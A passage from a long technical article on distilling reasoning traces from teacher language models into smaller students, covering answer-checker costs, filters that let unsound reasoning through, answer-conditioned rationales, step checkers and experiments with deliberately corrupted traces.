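> keeping 73%: $104 ÷ 0.73 = $142
>
> keeping 25%: $104 ÷ 0.25 = $414

With the faulty checker, generating the traces would cost almost as much as NovaSky's training run. The better checker adds the cost of having a small model read each solution, but that is cheap compared with having a large model write several thousand tokens.

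Similar mistakes have led other projects to reject correct solutions. NovaSky's test for programming problems assumed that the code was in the last code block of the response, and only about 25% of QwQ's solutions to one set passed. After the solutions were rewritten, over 90% passed. Hugging Face also used a rule-based checker, then had a Llama model recheck some of the rejected problems, which recovered 28,000 of them. Many had been rejected because the reference answer was in a format that the program could not compare.

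A checker that rejects good solutions also distorts the data. Single-number answers are easy to extract, while intervals, lists and formulas are not, so the surviving problems are probably simpler in form than the original set. Generating more solutions can replace the lost examples but can't correct this imbalance.

### Training on fewer examples

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to use less data. *Open R1* summarises two projects that reported strong results in early 2025 from about a thousand examples each. The first produced s1K, a dataset of 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash. After training on it, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The second, LIMO, used only 817 examples. Its creators suggest that a model that has already learned a lot of mathematics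 needs only a few well-built examples to start using that knowledge.

Part of s1's result came from appending the word "Wait" at test time when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. The savings from training on only 1,000 questions are also smaller than they look, because the researchers generated traces for about 59,000 questions before choosing those 1,000. Selection reduced the cost of training but not the cost of generating the traces.

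If LIMO's explanation is right, small datasets should work less well for small students, which know less to begin with. The students trained on R1's traces fit this, though not conclusively:

| Student | Parameters | Training data | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke Labs | 32 billion | 17,000 examples | 63.3% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32 billion | 800,000 examples | 66.7% |
| Bespoke Labs | 7 billion | 17,000 examples | 20.0% |
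| Hugging Face | 7 billion | 94,000 problems | 36.7% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 7 billion | 800,000 examples | 43.3% |

Bespoke Labs measured the scores for DeepSeek's students, which are lower than the 72.6% and 55.5% that DeepSeek reported. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the two larger students are one problem apart and the 7-billion-parameter students of Bespoke Labs and DeepSeek are seven apart. Part of the seven-problem gap comes from the starting models rather than the amount of data, because DeepSeek and Hugging Face started from versions of Qwen that specialise in mathematics and Bespoke Labs did not. Still, a project with a 7-billion-parameter student would be unwise to count on a thousand examples, and has little reason to when each trace costs only a cent or two.

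### Using a cheaper teacher

A smaller teacher writes more traces for the same money. Generation takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so a model a third of the size can write three traces of the same length for every one from the larger model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared teachers at equal compute and found that data from the weaker, cheaper model trained better reasoners than data from the stronger one.

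A smaller model can solve more problems than a larger one with the same compute because it can make more attempts at each. Suppose that three attempts by the smaller model take as much compute as one by the larger, and that the larger model solves a given problem half the time and the smaller one a quarter of the time. The three attempts have a 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 50% for the larger model's single attempt. Sometimes they produce two different correct solutions. The advantage disappears on problems that the smaller model can never solve. More attempts also mean more chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The paper does not establish exactly when the weaker model is the better teacher, but suggests that it depends on how many problems each model solves, how varied the solutions are, and how many of the correct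 answers rest on faulty reasoning.

The experiments date from before reasoning models, whose traces are much longer. More recent evidence also suggests that a larger or stronger teacher is not necessarily better, though it doesn't repeat the test at equal compute. The OpenThoughts project trained better students on traces from QwQ-32B than on traces from the stronger R1. Griot and colleagues compared their 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher with gpt-oss-120B, which is less than a third of the size. The smaller teacher answered about as many questions correctly, with traces roughly half as long. The 9-billion-parameter student reached 86.6% accuracy with either teacher. Two other students did better with the smaller teacher: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 75.4% rather than 71.5%, and a 0.8-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% rather than 53.2%.

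These gains for the smaller teacher may not reflect better reasoning. Griot and colleagues cut off every student's response at 8,192 tokens, and students of the wordier Qwen teacher reached that limit more often. The Llama student reached it in 6.1% of responses after training on Qwen traces and 1.8% after training on gpt-oss traces, a gap about as large as the one in accuracy. But there is no sign that the smaller teacher harmed its students, and its shorter traces halved the time needed to train the 9-billion-parameter student, from 26.7 to 13.3 GPU-hours.

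A project that trains its own teacher by reinforcement learning already has many traces, because the teacher writes them during training. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* proposes training students on these traces. One of its mathematics teachers had produced 239,592 solutions during training, and reusing them avoided generating 96,000 new ones. Reuse saved very little compute in these experiments. Generating 163,840 new programming solutions took only two GPU-hours because they averaged about 107 tokens, while training each mathematics teacher had taken about 770 GPU-hours. Reuse would save far more compute if the traces were several thousand tokens long and came from a much larger teacher.

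### What providers allow

The cheapest suitable teacher may be legally off limits. In 2025 the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. It is unclear what counts as competing. The ban clearly covers a company that distils a general-purpose assistant for sale. It arguably doesn't cover a hospital that trains a small model to sort its own paperwork, but the hospital would need a lawyer's opinion or the provider's permission to be sure. Closed providers also tend to show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a customer may pay for a long trace and never see it.

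Open models avoid both problems. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware gets the full reasoning trace. NovaSky, Bespoke Labs, Hugging Face, and Griot and colleagues all used open models to write their traces.

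## What a check of the final answer lets through

Most projects use the final-answer filter to decide which traces to train on. A program finds the final answer in each trace, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and keeps the trace only if the result matches the known answer. *DAIS* (2026), a recent method for training students on intermediate questions, still starts this way. It keeps the first rationale whose answer matches and drops the question if none does. It also requires each substantive step to rest on the question or on earlier steps.

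*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind the plain filter that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is surely true on average, but the size of the difference depends on the questions and the teacher.

### How much bad reasoning survives

Suppose that a share *p* of the teacher's traces is sound, and that an unsound trace still reaches the right answer with probability *q*. Assume for now that sound reasoning always ends correctly. Out of 1,000 traces, all 1,000*p* sound ones pass the filter, along with 1,000(1 − *p*)*q* unsound ones. The unsound share of the kept traces is therefore:

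> (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

| Case | p | q | Sound traces kept | Unsound traces kept | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, teacher sound half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 500 | 125 | 20% |
| Numerical answer, same teacher | 0.5 | 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Four options, hard questions | 0.1 | 0.25 | 100 | 225 | 69% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound traces by *q*. With four options, it cuts that ratio to a quarter, which is a big improvement if the ratio starts at 1 to 1 but not much help if it starts at 9 to 1. The filter works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where *q* is high, and on hard questions, where *p* is low. When possible, it is usually better to delete the options and ask for the answer itself.

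Guessing at random gives *q* = 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise *q* to about 0.3. With yes-or-no questions, *q* is at least 0.5. They list the many poor rationales this lets through as a limitation of their method.

An unsound trace can also succeed without luck. If its error is local, such as a false product that later lines don't use, it almost always reaches the right answer, so *q* can be well above 0.02 even when the answer is a number. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in solutions written by twelve open models. Of the solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.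 The last two sets contain olympiad-level problems. With *q* at 0.02, the formula gives the Omni-MATH figure only if fewer than 2% of all the traces were sound. With *q* at 0.25, about 19% would be sound, which is more plausible.

These percentages come from two-year-old models, and current teachers make far fewer mistakes on the same problems. The experts' standard was also strict, since a missing justification could count as an error. But projects tend to move to harder problems as their teachers improve, so *p* doesn't necessarily rise.

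The assumption that sound reasoning always reaches the correct answer is nearly right for mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that in fewer than 1% of cases the experts saw no error in a solution whose answer didn't match the reference. The assumption is less safe where the answer key is debatable. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been if he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the key lists train station as correct, so the filter discards a sensible trace that ends with the airport. If only a share *s* of sound traces match the key, *sp* replaces *p* in the formula, and the unsound share rises. A program that fails to find the answer in many solutions, like NovaSky's, wastes money but doesn't change the unsound share if it fails equally often on sound and unsound traces.

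Repeated attempts make the problem worse on questions where the teacher can only guess. A single guess among four options passes 25% of the time, but at least one of four independent guesses passes 68% of the time, and at least one of sixteen passes 99%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistake, so the true figures are lower, but every trace kept this way is unsound. When Zelikman and colleagues drew more varied attempts from their model, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became much more common, and the models they trained on these attempts were worse.

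### Questions the teacher gets wrong

When no attempt reaches the known answer, the simplest response is to drop the question, but this tilts the training set toward easy questions. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. Without help, it produced usable rationales for 69.7% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA but only 25.0% of those in GSM8K, so the other three-quarters of the mathematics problems, presumably the harder ones, added nothing to the training set.

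In each round of their method, STaR, the model answers every question, and a filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer. For each question the model gets wrong, Zelikman and colleagues mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model write a rationale that leads to it, which they call *rationalization*. They leave the hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer alone. They then train the original model on both kinds of rationale and use the trained model in the next round.

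On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on rationales it wrote under STaR without seeing the answer, and 72.5% when rationales written with the answer shown were added. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the same three GPT-J setups scored 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. Showing the answer helped on the multiple-choice questions but made little difference on the math problems, where rationales written with the answer shown covered only 0.5% of the training set.

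Some of the rationales were empty. Zelikman and colleagues describe a pattern in which the model writes that the answer must have a certain property, asserts that the correct option has it, and concludes that this option is the answer. Such a rationale always passes the filter, even though the same argument would support any other option equally well.

### What the student learns from answer-shown rationales

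STaR's results don't isolate the effect of seeing the answer, because the rationales written with the answer shown also added new questions to the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request to reason toward it. Both sets passed the same final-answer filter. Lee and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

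| Test | Answer hidden from teacher | Answer shown to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, a sample of MATH | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The damage increased with difficulty, but on the multiple-choice tests the differences were within the noise. In the same experiment with programming problems, the student scored about nine points lower, even though every program it trained on had passed its tests.

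The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of answer-shown traces, compared with 26.6% of the others. Lee and colleagues took the 438 early-answer traces and deleted the one line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8% on MATH-500 instead of 64.2%. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%, and with more neutral wording it scored about 94%. Most of the harm therefore came from prompting the teacher to work toward the answer, and only about a point came from showing it the answer.

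This experiment is the best evidence against rationales written with the answer shown, but it mostly concerns a model trained on its own output. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, so its score had a lot of room to fall and almost none to rise. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model started at 79.6% and improved with both sets of rationales, reaching 89.7% with the answer hidden and 82.4% with it shown. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the larger model's traces, showing the answer lowered the student's score by 16.8 points in one run and 4.0 in another, and made practically no difference in the third.

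They also copied STaR's procedure, showing the teacher the answer only for problems it had failed. Adding the problems it then solved to the training data lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 1.5 points. For mathematics with a modern reasoning model, dropping the failed problems is better. The case for keeping them is stronger for a weak model on multiple-choice questions, where STaR gained nearly four points this way. Crowdworkers were also more likely to rank the STaR-trained model's rationales above those it wrote before training. However, neither group of researchers reported how often the student's reasoning was sound.

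A student model trained for medical diagnosis picked up a more obvious habit, referring to a correct answer it had not been given. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 case reports with their diagnoses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the teacher's reasoning traces. They told the teacher not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end of its reasoning, but it still often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The student never saw a diagnosis at test time, yet it wrote such a phrase in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those.

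Deleting the phrases from the training traces raised the student's accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The gain is small because the cases in which the original student had named a wrong disease were hard anyway. The student trained on cleaned traces got only 10.6% of them right. Singh and colleagues didn't train a student on traces written without the diagnosis, so their results measure how much the phrases lowered accuracy, but not the effect of showing the answer. All the scores are also poor compared with a simple text search that returns the diagnosis of the most similar case, which was right 39% of the time.

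Giving a teacher a wrong answer is another way to test whether it derives answers or only justifies the ones it is given. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), a teacher shown a randomly chosen wrong answer reasoned its way to that answer in 59.1% of cases, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated reasoning that imitated the mistakes of seventh-grade pupils. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a pupil's wrong answer and asked for reasoning that would naturally lead to that answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The model correctly worked out that the package held 10 spoons, then added a meaningless line, "10 − 6 = 4", to reach the pupil's answer of 4. A second model judged 26,584 such traces and gave 23.8% the lowest score, which it was told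 to use for forced endings like this one and for incoherent arithmetic. Ikram and colleagues also hid the last line of each trace and had a small fine-tuned model continue from the rest. It reached the intended answer for 42.9% of the traces. That model scored only 70.2% on the test set for which they had trained it, so its own errors caused some of the failures. It is easier to reach a right answer without forcing the ending than a wrong one, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary training data.

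*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models reason better when they are shown the correct answer, and found no consistent benefit. Magister and colleagues had thought in 2022 that it helps, because PaLM, an older model, seemed mostly to repair a faulty step when it was shown the answer. In the 2026 tests, knowing the answer made no significant difference to how well the models spotted faulty steps in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the models wrote their own reasoning for GSM8K problems, its automatic quality scores fell slightly for all four. These scores measure things like grammar and relevance to the question, so a drop of a point or so is weak evidence about whether the reasoning is valid. Scores rose on one reading-comprehension set, but there the scoring compares the trace with the correct option, so copying the answer is enough to raise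 them.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher not to mention the answer made the traces look less like the answer but strengthened the answer's influence on how they unfolded. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid it. An instruction to derive the result first, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, gives the model a task other than avoiding the answer.

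### OpenThoughts: filters that didn't help

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found no benefit from training students only on the traces that pass the filter, though students should learn more from those traces if the filter removes bad reasoning. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build training data. In each one, they made 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They settled each stage of the process before moving to the next, and usually used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

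To compare filters, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and drew 31,600 examples from whatever was left. These are the results for mathematics questions:

| Filter | Average on mathematics tests | Average on all eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 examples | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| No non-English answers | 63.1 | 41.1 |
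| Answers a GPT model accepts as correct | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| No long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |

The standard errors on the mathematics tests are about one point, so most of these differences mean little. But filtering answers with a GPT model's check led to a score 3.4 points lower than using a random selection of the same size. The best filter was a text classifier for programming and keeping the longest answers for science, but neither clearly beat training without a filter. Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

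Asking the teacher the same question several times was more useful. For a fixed number of examples, 16 answers to each question worked about as well as one answer each to many more questions, and slightly better on mathematics. A dataset can therefore be made sixteen times larger without finding new questions. Guha and colleagues used this method to build a set of 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 55.3% on twelve tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own student of that size.

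The choice of teacher also mattered. R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming test, by 8 on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet when the training questions were mathematical, QwQ's students averaged 71.6 on the mathematics tests and R1's averaged 64.8. Students of a third reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 49.0, so smaller teachers aren't always better. The experiments don't explain why QwQ was the best teacher of the three.

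One plausible reason filtering didn't help is that a strong teacher produces few unsound traces to remove. If 90% of its traces are sound and *q* is 0.02, the filter lowers the unsound share from 10% to 0.2%, but this replaces only a tenth of the data. Another plausible reason is that a trace with a wrong answer can contain thousands of tokens of good reasoning, which the student also learns to imitate.

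The tilt toward easy questions may matter more. Guha and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions and found that the best methods kept those that a model rated hardest or answered at greatest length. For mathematics and programming questions, these methods beat random choice by 4 to 6 points on average. A teacher fails most often on hard questions, so an answer filter removes many of the most valuable examples.

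The results don't rule out that a better filter would help. A GPT model used as a filter makes mistakes that comparison with a trusted answer key would avoid, and it probably makes more of them on hard questions. The tests also measured only accuracy, so they would not have detected whether a student trained on unfiltered traces reached as many right answers with worse reasoning.

### Eleven teachers for one student

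The share of a teacher's rationales that pass the filter can be a poor guide to which teacher is best. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared 11 teachers using a 3-billion-parameter student. The task was to diagnose faults in a motor-driven spacecraft hinge from simulated sensor readings. The rank correlation between the share of a teacher's rationales that passed and its student's score was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero; a value of 1 would mean that both put the teachers in the same order. The student's score had a correlation of −0.07 with the teacher's own accuracy on the task, and 0.92 with the number of rationales that passed.

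That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the teachers with the best students may just have supplied more data. To control costs, Sun and colleagues set a different generation target for each teacher, and the number of kept rationales ranged from 111 to 2,044. They also trained each student only once. The two worst students, which had learned from the teachers with the longest rationales, often failed to produce output in the required format, which is a separate problem from bad reasoning.

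The filter didn't test reasoning either. The teachers saw the correct diagnosis and had to copy it, so agreement with the known answer was nearly guaranteed. The other checks covered the format, whether each quoted number appeared in the sensor data, and whether the teacher had mentioned being given the answer. A low pass rate could mean little more than untidy output. The rationales may not have been worth generating for accuracy. The same small model scored 0.868 out of 1 after training on 8,000 diagnoses without reasoning, while the best student trained on rationales scored 0.780 with far fewer labelled records.

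### Checking every step

A filter that looks only at the final answer can be directly improved by checking each step. Developers can train a process reward model, which scores each step, or prompt a general model to criticise the solution line by line. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the available process reward models generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than prompted general models. One likely cause is how developers label the training steps. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct final answer. A wrong step that later steps ignore therefore gets a good rating, so this method has the same weakness as the answer filter. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, did better.

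Newer general models still make many mistakes. The four models that Ling and colleagues tested judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly without seeing the answer, and found the first faulty step in 58% to 66% of cases. They were better at finding logically invalid steps (71% to 77%) than at finding a group of faults that included missing conditions (48% to 59%). Most of the four are small and cheap, as a project would want for reading hundreds of thousands of traces. The strongest models of late 2026 are presumably more accurate but would cost far more to run.

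Some of the flagged errors are false alarms. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined 90 solutions with the right answer in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had flagged a step. Some of the flagged steps were real errors. Others were correct steps, reasonable assumptions or text that made no claim, such as an opening remark about breaking the problem down. The paper also found that step checkers were more reliable than answer checkers when they accepted only a few solutions, and less reliable when they had to accept most of the good ones. A step checker therefore suits a project that has many more traces than it needs.

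False alarms add up over a long trace. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound nine-step solution passes with probability 0.98⁹, or 83%, and a sound 100-step trace passes only 13% of the time. Reasoning traces also contain real mistakes that the model later corrects, and a checker that rejects any trace with a wrong step would discard those traces too. To keep them, the checker has to determine whether the final argument still depends on the mistake, which is harder than judging one step at a time.

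## Wrong steps, missing steps and errors that spread

No affordable check removes every faulty step, so some end up in the training data. To measure the harm, researchers damage clean rationales in known ways, train a student on each version and compare the students' accuracy.

### Damaged arithmetic traces

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, generated the rationales with software, which let them control every error. Their program worked through each calculation by the usual school method and printed each value as it changed. For 5 + 6, the trace includes the two digits, their sum of 11 and the carry of 1. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 such traces per task and tested it on 1,000 new problems. The tasks were the four arithmetic operations and finding the median of up to ten numbers.

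Training on clean traces instead of answers alone raised the student's score only slightly on ten-digit addition, from 97.2% to 100%. The score rose from 39.6% to 90.7% on five-digit multiplication and from 30.6% to 97% on medians.

Havrilla and Iyer then flipped digits at random or deleted lines from the finished traces. They varied how many traces they damaged and how badly, but never altered the problem itself. For addition, no amount of damage made a difference while part of the dataset stayed clean. These are the results when they damaged every trace:

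| Damage to every training trace | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 70% of digits flipped | 100% |
| 90% of digits flipped | about 0% |
| 75% of lines deleted | 60% |
| All lines deleted, leaving only the answer | 91% |

A student trained on answers alone had no such protection against flipped digits, and its accuracy fell linearly towards zero as the share of damaged examples rose.

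Accuracy fell more easily on harder tasks. On medians, the student tolerated flips in a quarter of the digits, but heavier damage to every trace lowered its accuracy to about 50%. It could still pick the middle number from a list of odd length, but for lists of even length it often miscalculated the mean of the two middle numbers. When one student learned all four operations together, it did worse on multiplication and division. The traces for those operations don't spell out the additions and subtractions inside them, so the student had to do each one in a single step and made its mistakes there.

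Deleting every line did less harm than deleting three-quarters of them. Havrilla and Iyer attribute this to the variety of the damaged traces, which each omit different lines, so the student can't predict which line should come next. It probably also learns to skip lines at random, including ones it needs. When every line is deleted, the task is consistent again, and a student can learn to add without written steps. This would not work for medians, where the student scored only 30.6% from answers alone.

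Missing steps don't always make a student model less accurate. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) cites Dualformer, a model whose solutions became more accurate when its developers removed steps from the search-algorithm traces used to train it. Search traces record many dead ends, so removing lines from them probably does less harm than removing lines from a column addition.

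### Why random digits do so little harm

Part of the explanation is simple statistics. Suppose that software replaces 70% of the digits in a dataset with random ones from 0 to 9. One replacement in ten happens to restore the original digit, so the chance of finding the right digit in any position is

> 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

while each of the nine wrong digits has a chance of 0.07. The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these frequencies. A student that always writes its most probable digit will therefore still write the right one, since that digit is five times as likely as any other. At 100% replacement, all ten digits are equally likely and there is nothing left to learn. If a flip always produces a different digit, that point comes at 90%, where Havrilla and Iyer's student failed completely. In a finer series of tests, accuracy on addition started to collapse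 at about 75%, perhaps because the student also had to work from damaged earlier lines.

Havrilla and Iyer propose a further reason: the student can look back at several earlier steps and rely less on any one of them. Take the local error from the multiplication of 47 × 6:

> 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = 42. 240 + 42 = 282.

To predict the 240 in the last line, the student gains nothing by copying the 250. It does better by going back to the question, or to the "40 × 6" on the first line, and working out the product again. Once it has 240 and 42, both correct, it can predict 282. Training on many such examples rewards a student for checking its next token against everything that came before. With a propagated error, the same habit fails:

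> 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = 42. **250** + 42 = **292**.

Now the wrong product, 292, predicts the last line better than the question does, because 47 × 6 is 282. The example rewards the student for relying on the latest number it has written. In use, the student would then carry any mistake of its own into the answer.

This explanation is plausible, but Havrilla and Iyer did not look inside the model to see which steps it used. Their evidence is that errors that spread did much more harm than errors that did not.

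### Errors that spread through the trace

To produce propagated errors, Havrilla and Iyer changed numbers while the program was still running, so that every later line used the wrong value. They did this in all 20,000 traces and varied the intensity, the chance that the program alters a number as it creates it. Above an intensity of 0.5, the student failed on every task. When computing medians, it was already unreliable above 0.3 and could no longer learn how or even when to divide by two. GPT-4 was even more vulnerable to propagated errors in its prompt examples, and failed completely when only a small share of the examples was damaged.

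But the comparison with flipped digits exaggerates the difference. Flipping a digit in a finished trace changes only that digit, while altering a number during the calculation affects everything that depends on it. If a result depends on a chain of ten numbers and each has a 30% chance of being altered, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of those chains are error-free. An intensity of 0.3 therefore damages a trace much more than flipping 30% of its digits. Altered numbers can also make the program take the wrong branch or run too long, and Havrilla and Iyer note that some traces became much longer. They also describe performance on addition as perfect until the rate of flips or deletions reaches 80%, which doesn't fit the 60% score they report with three-quarters of the lines deleted.

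Havrilla and Iyer conclude that developers should filter out examples with many propagated errors but can tolerate low or moderate amounts of local error. The final-answer filter does roughly this, since it lets local errors through and catches most errors that reach the answer. But they tested propagated errors only in datasets where every trace was damaged, so their results don't show how much harm a few bad traces would do in a mostly clean dataset.

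### Long traces with wrong content or broken order

A year later, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) at NovaSky, the Berkeley group behind Sky-T1, ran similar tests on long reasoning traces. For *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, they took 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview had solved a mathematics problem correctly, damaged them in various ways, and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained one copy on the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer.

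Each of QwQ's responses has a long section of thoughts, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy written solution. To alter the structure, Li and colleagues had a Llama model split the thoughts into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the written solution intact.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
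|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

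(The paper gives the original student's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2. The correction matters for the shuffled traces, which raised the average slightly instead of lowering it.)

In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. They dropped the original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", when they published the paper in November 2025.

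The subtitle was too strong. When every digit was random, the student's average fell to 2.7, far below the result of any change to the structure, so content does matter once none of it is reliable. The statistics of random digits also predict the sharp fall in the average as the share of random digits rises from 70% to 100%.

The amounts of damage aren't comparable either. When Li and colleagues shuffled or deleted only a third of the steps, the average score was 62.3 in both cases, and when they replaced a third, it was 63.7. These scores are about the same as for wrong answers or 70% random digits. Structural damage looks much worse only when it affects at least two-thirds of the steps.

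Two of the structural changes alter more than structure. Deleting every step leaves only the written solution, so the student learns to write short answers. Its responses to AIME problems shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 620, which could lower its score regardless of any break in the logic. Replacing steps with steps from other problems changes the content of the reasoning as well as its order. For example, a step about counting arrangements may be sound but irrelevant to a geometry problem.

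Shuffling is the cleanest test because it keeps every step and the full length. It removed most of the benefit of training, and on MATH-500 it left the student three points worse than before training. The student's writing also became incoherent. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and it referred to calculations it had never made. The multiplication example suggests why. If "240 + 42 = 282" comes first, the student has to predict both numbers before the lines that produce them. Like a propagated error, shuffling leaves the student without the earlier steps that would help it predict the next one, even though every line is true.

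### How much the small differences mean

The other half of the claim, that wrong content does little harm, is based on small differences between noisy scores. Each of the 30 AIME questions is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points on the four-test average. The student trained on wrong answers solved nine AIME questions, and the one trained on correct answers solved twelve. Those three questions account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between their averages.

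Another experiment by Li and colleagues, which removed sentences containing words such as "wait" from the traces, gives an idea of the noise. Removing 20% of these sentences gave an average of 62.3, removing 50% gave 65.9 and removing all of them gave 63.0. There is no obvious reason why removing half should be better than removing a fifth, so differences of three points probably mean little. The gap between correct and wrong answers could be zero, or twice as large as it looks. Taken at face value, the gap is about a quarter of the 12.1 points gained by training on correct traces, which is a larger loss than "3.2% lower accuracy" suggests.

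Li and colleagues sorted QwQ's traces by exact matching, so some of the answers they counted as wrong were probably right. NovaSky's checking program also used exact matching, and at the rates that Bespoke Labs reported, almost two-thirds of the R1 solutions it rejected were right.

The student was also large and already good at mathematics. It scored 84.8% on MATH-500 before training, so it had little need to learn arithmetic from the traces. On OlympiadBench, students trained on clean traces did about as well as the same models before training when those were given 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and scored on the best one. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Li and colleagues trained seven other students on clean traces but did not repeat the damage tests on them.

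Random digits are also a poor model of real mistakes. They corrupt more of the text than real mistakes do, because no competent teacher writes nonsense in every line. But they are easier for a student to overcome, because random errors cancel out over thousands of examples and habitual ones don't. If a teacher always writes 7 × 8 = 54, then 54 is the most common answer in the training data, and the student will probably learn it.

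### Real mistakes and smaller students

More recent experiments use mistakes that teachers actually made. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They sorted these into 22,222 with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, and trained separate copies of four students on the two sets. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

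| Student | Before training | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

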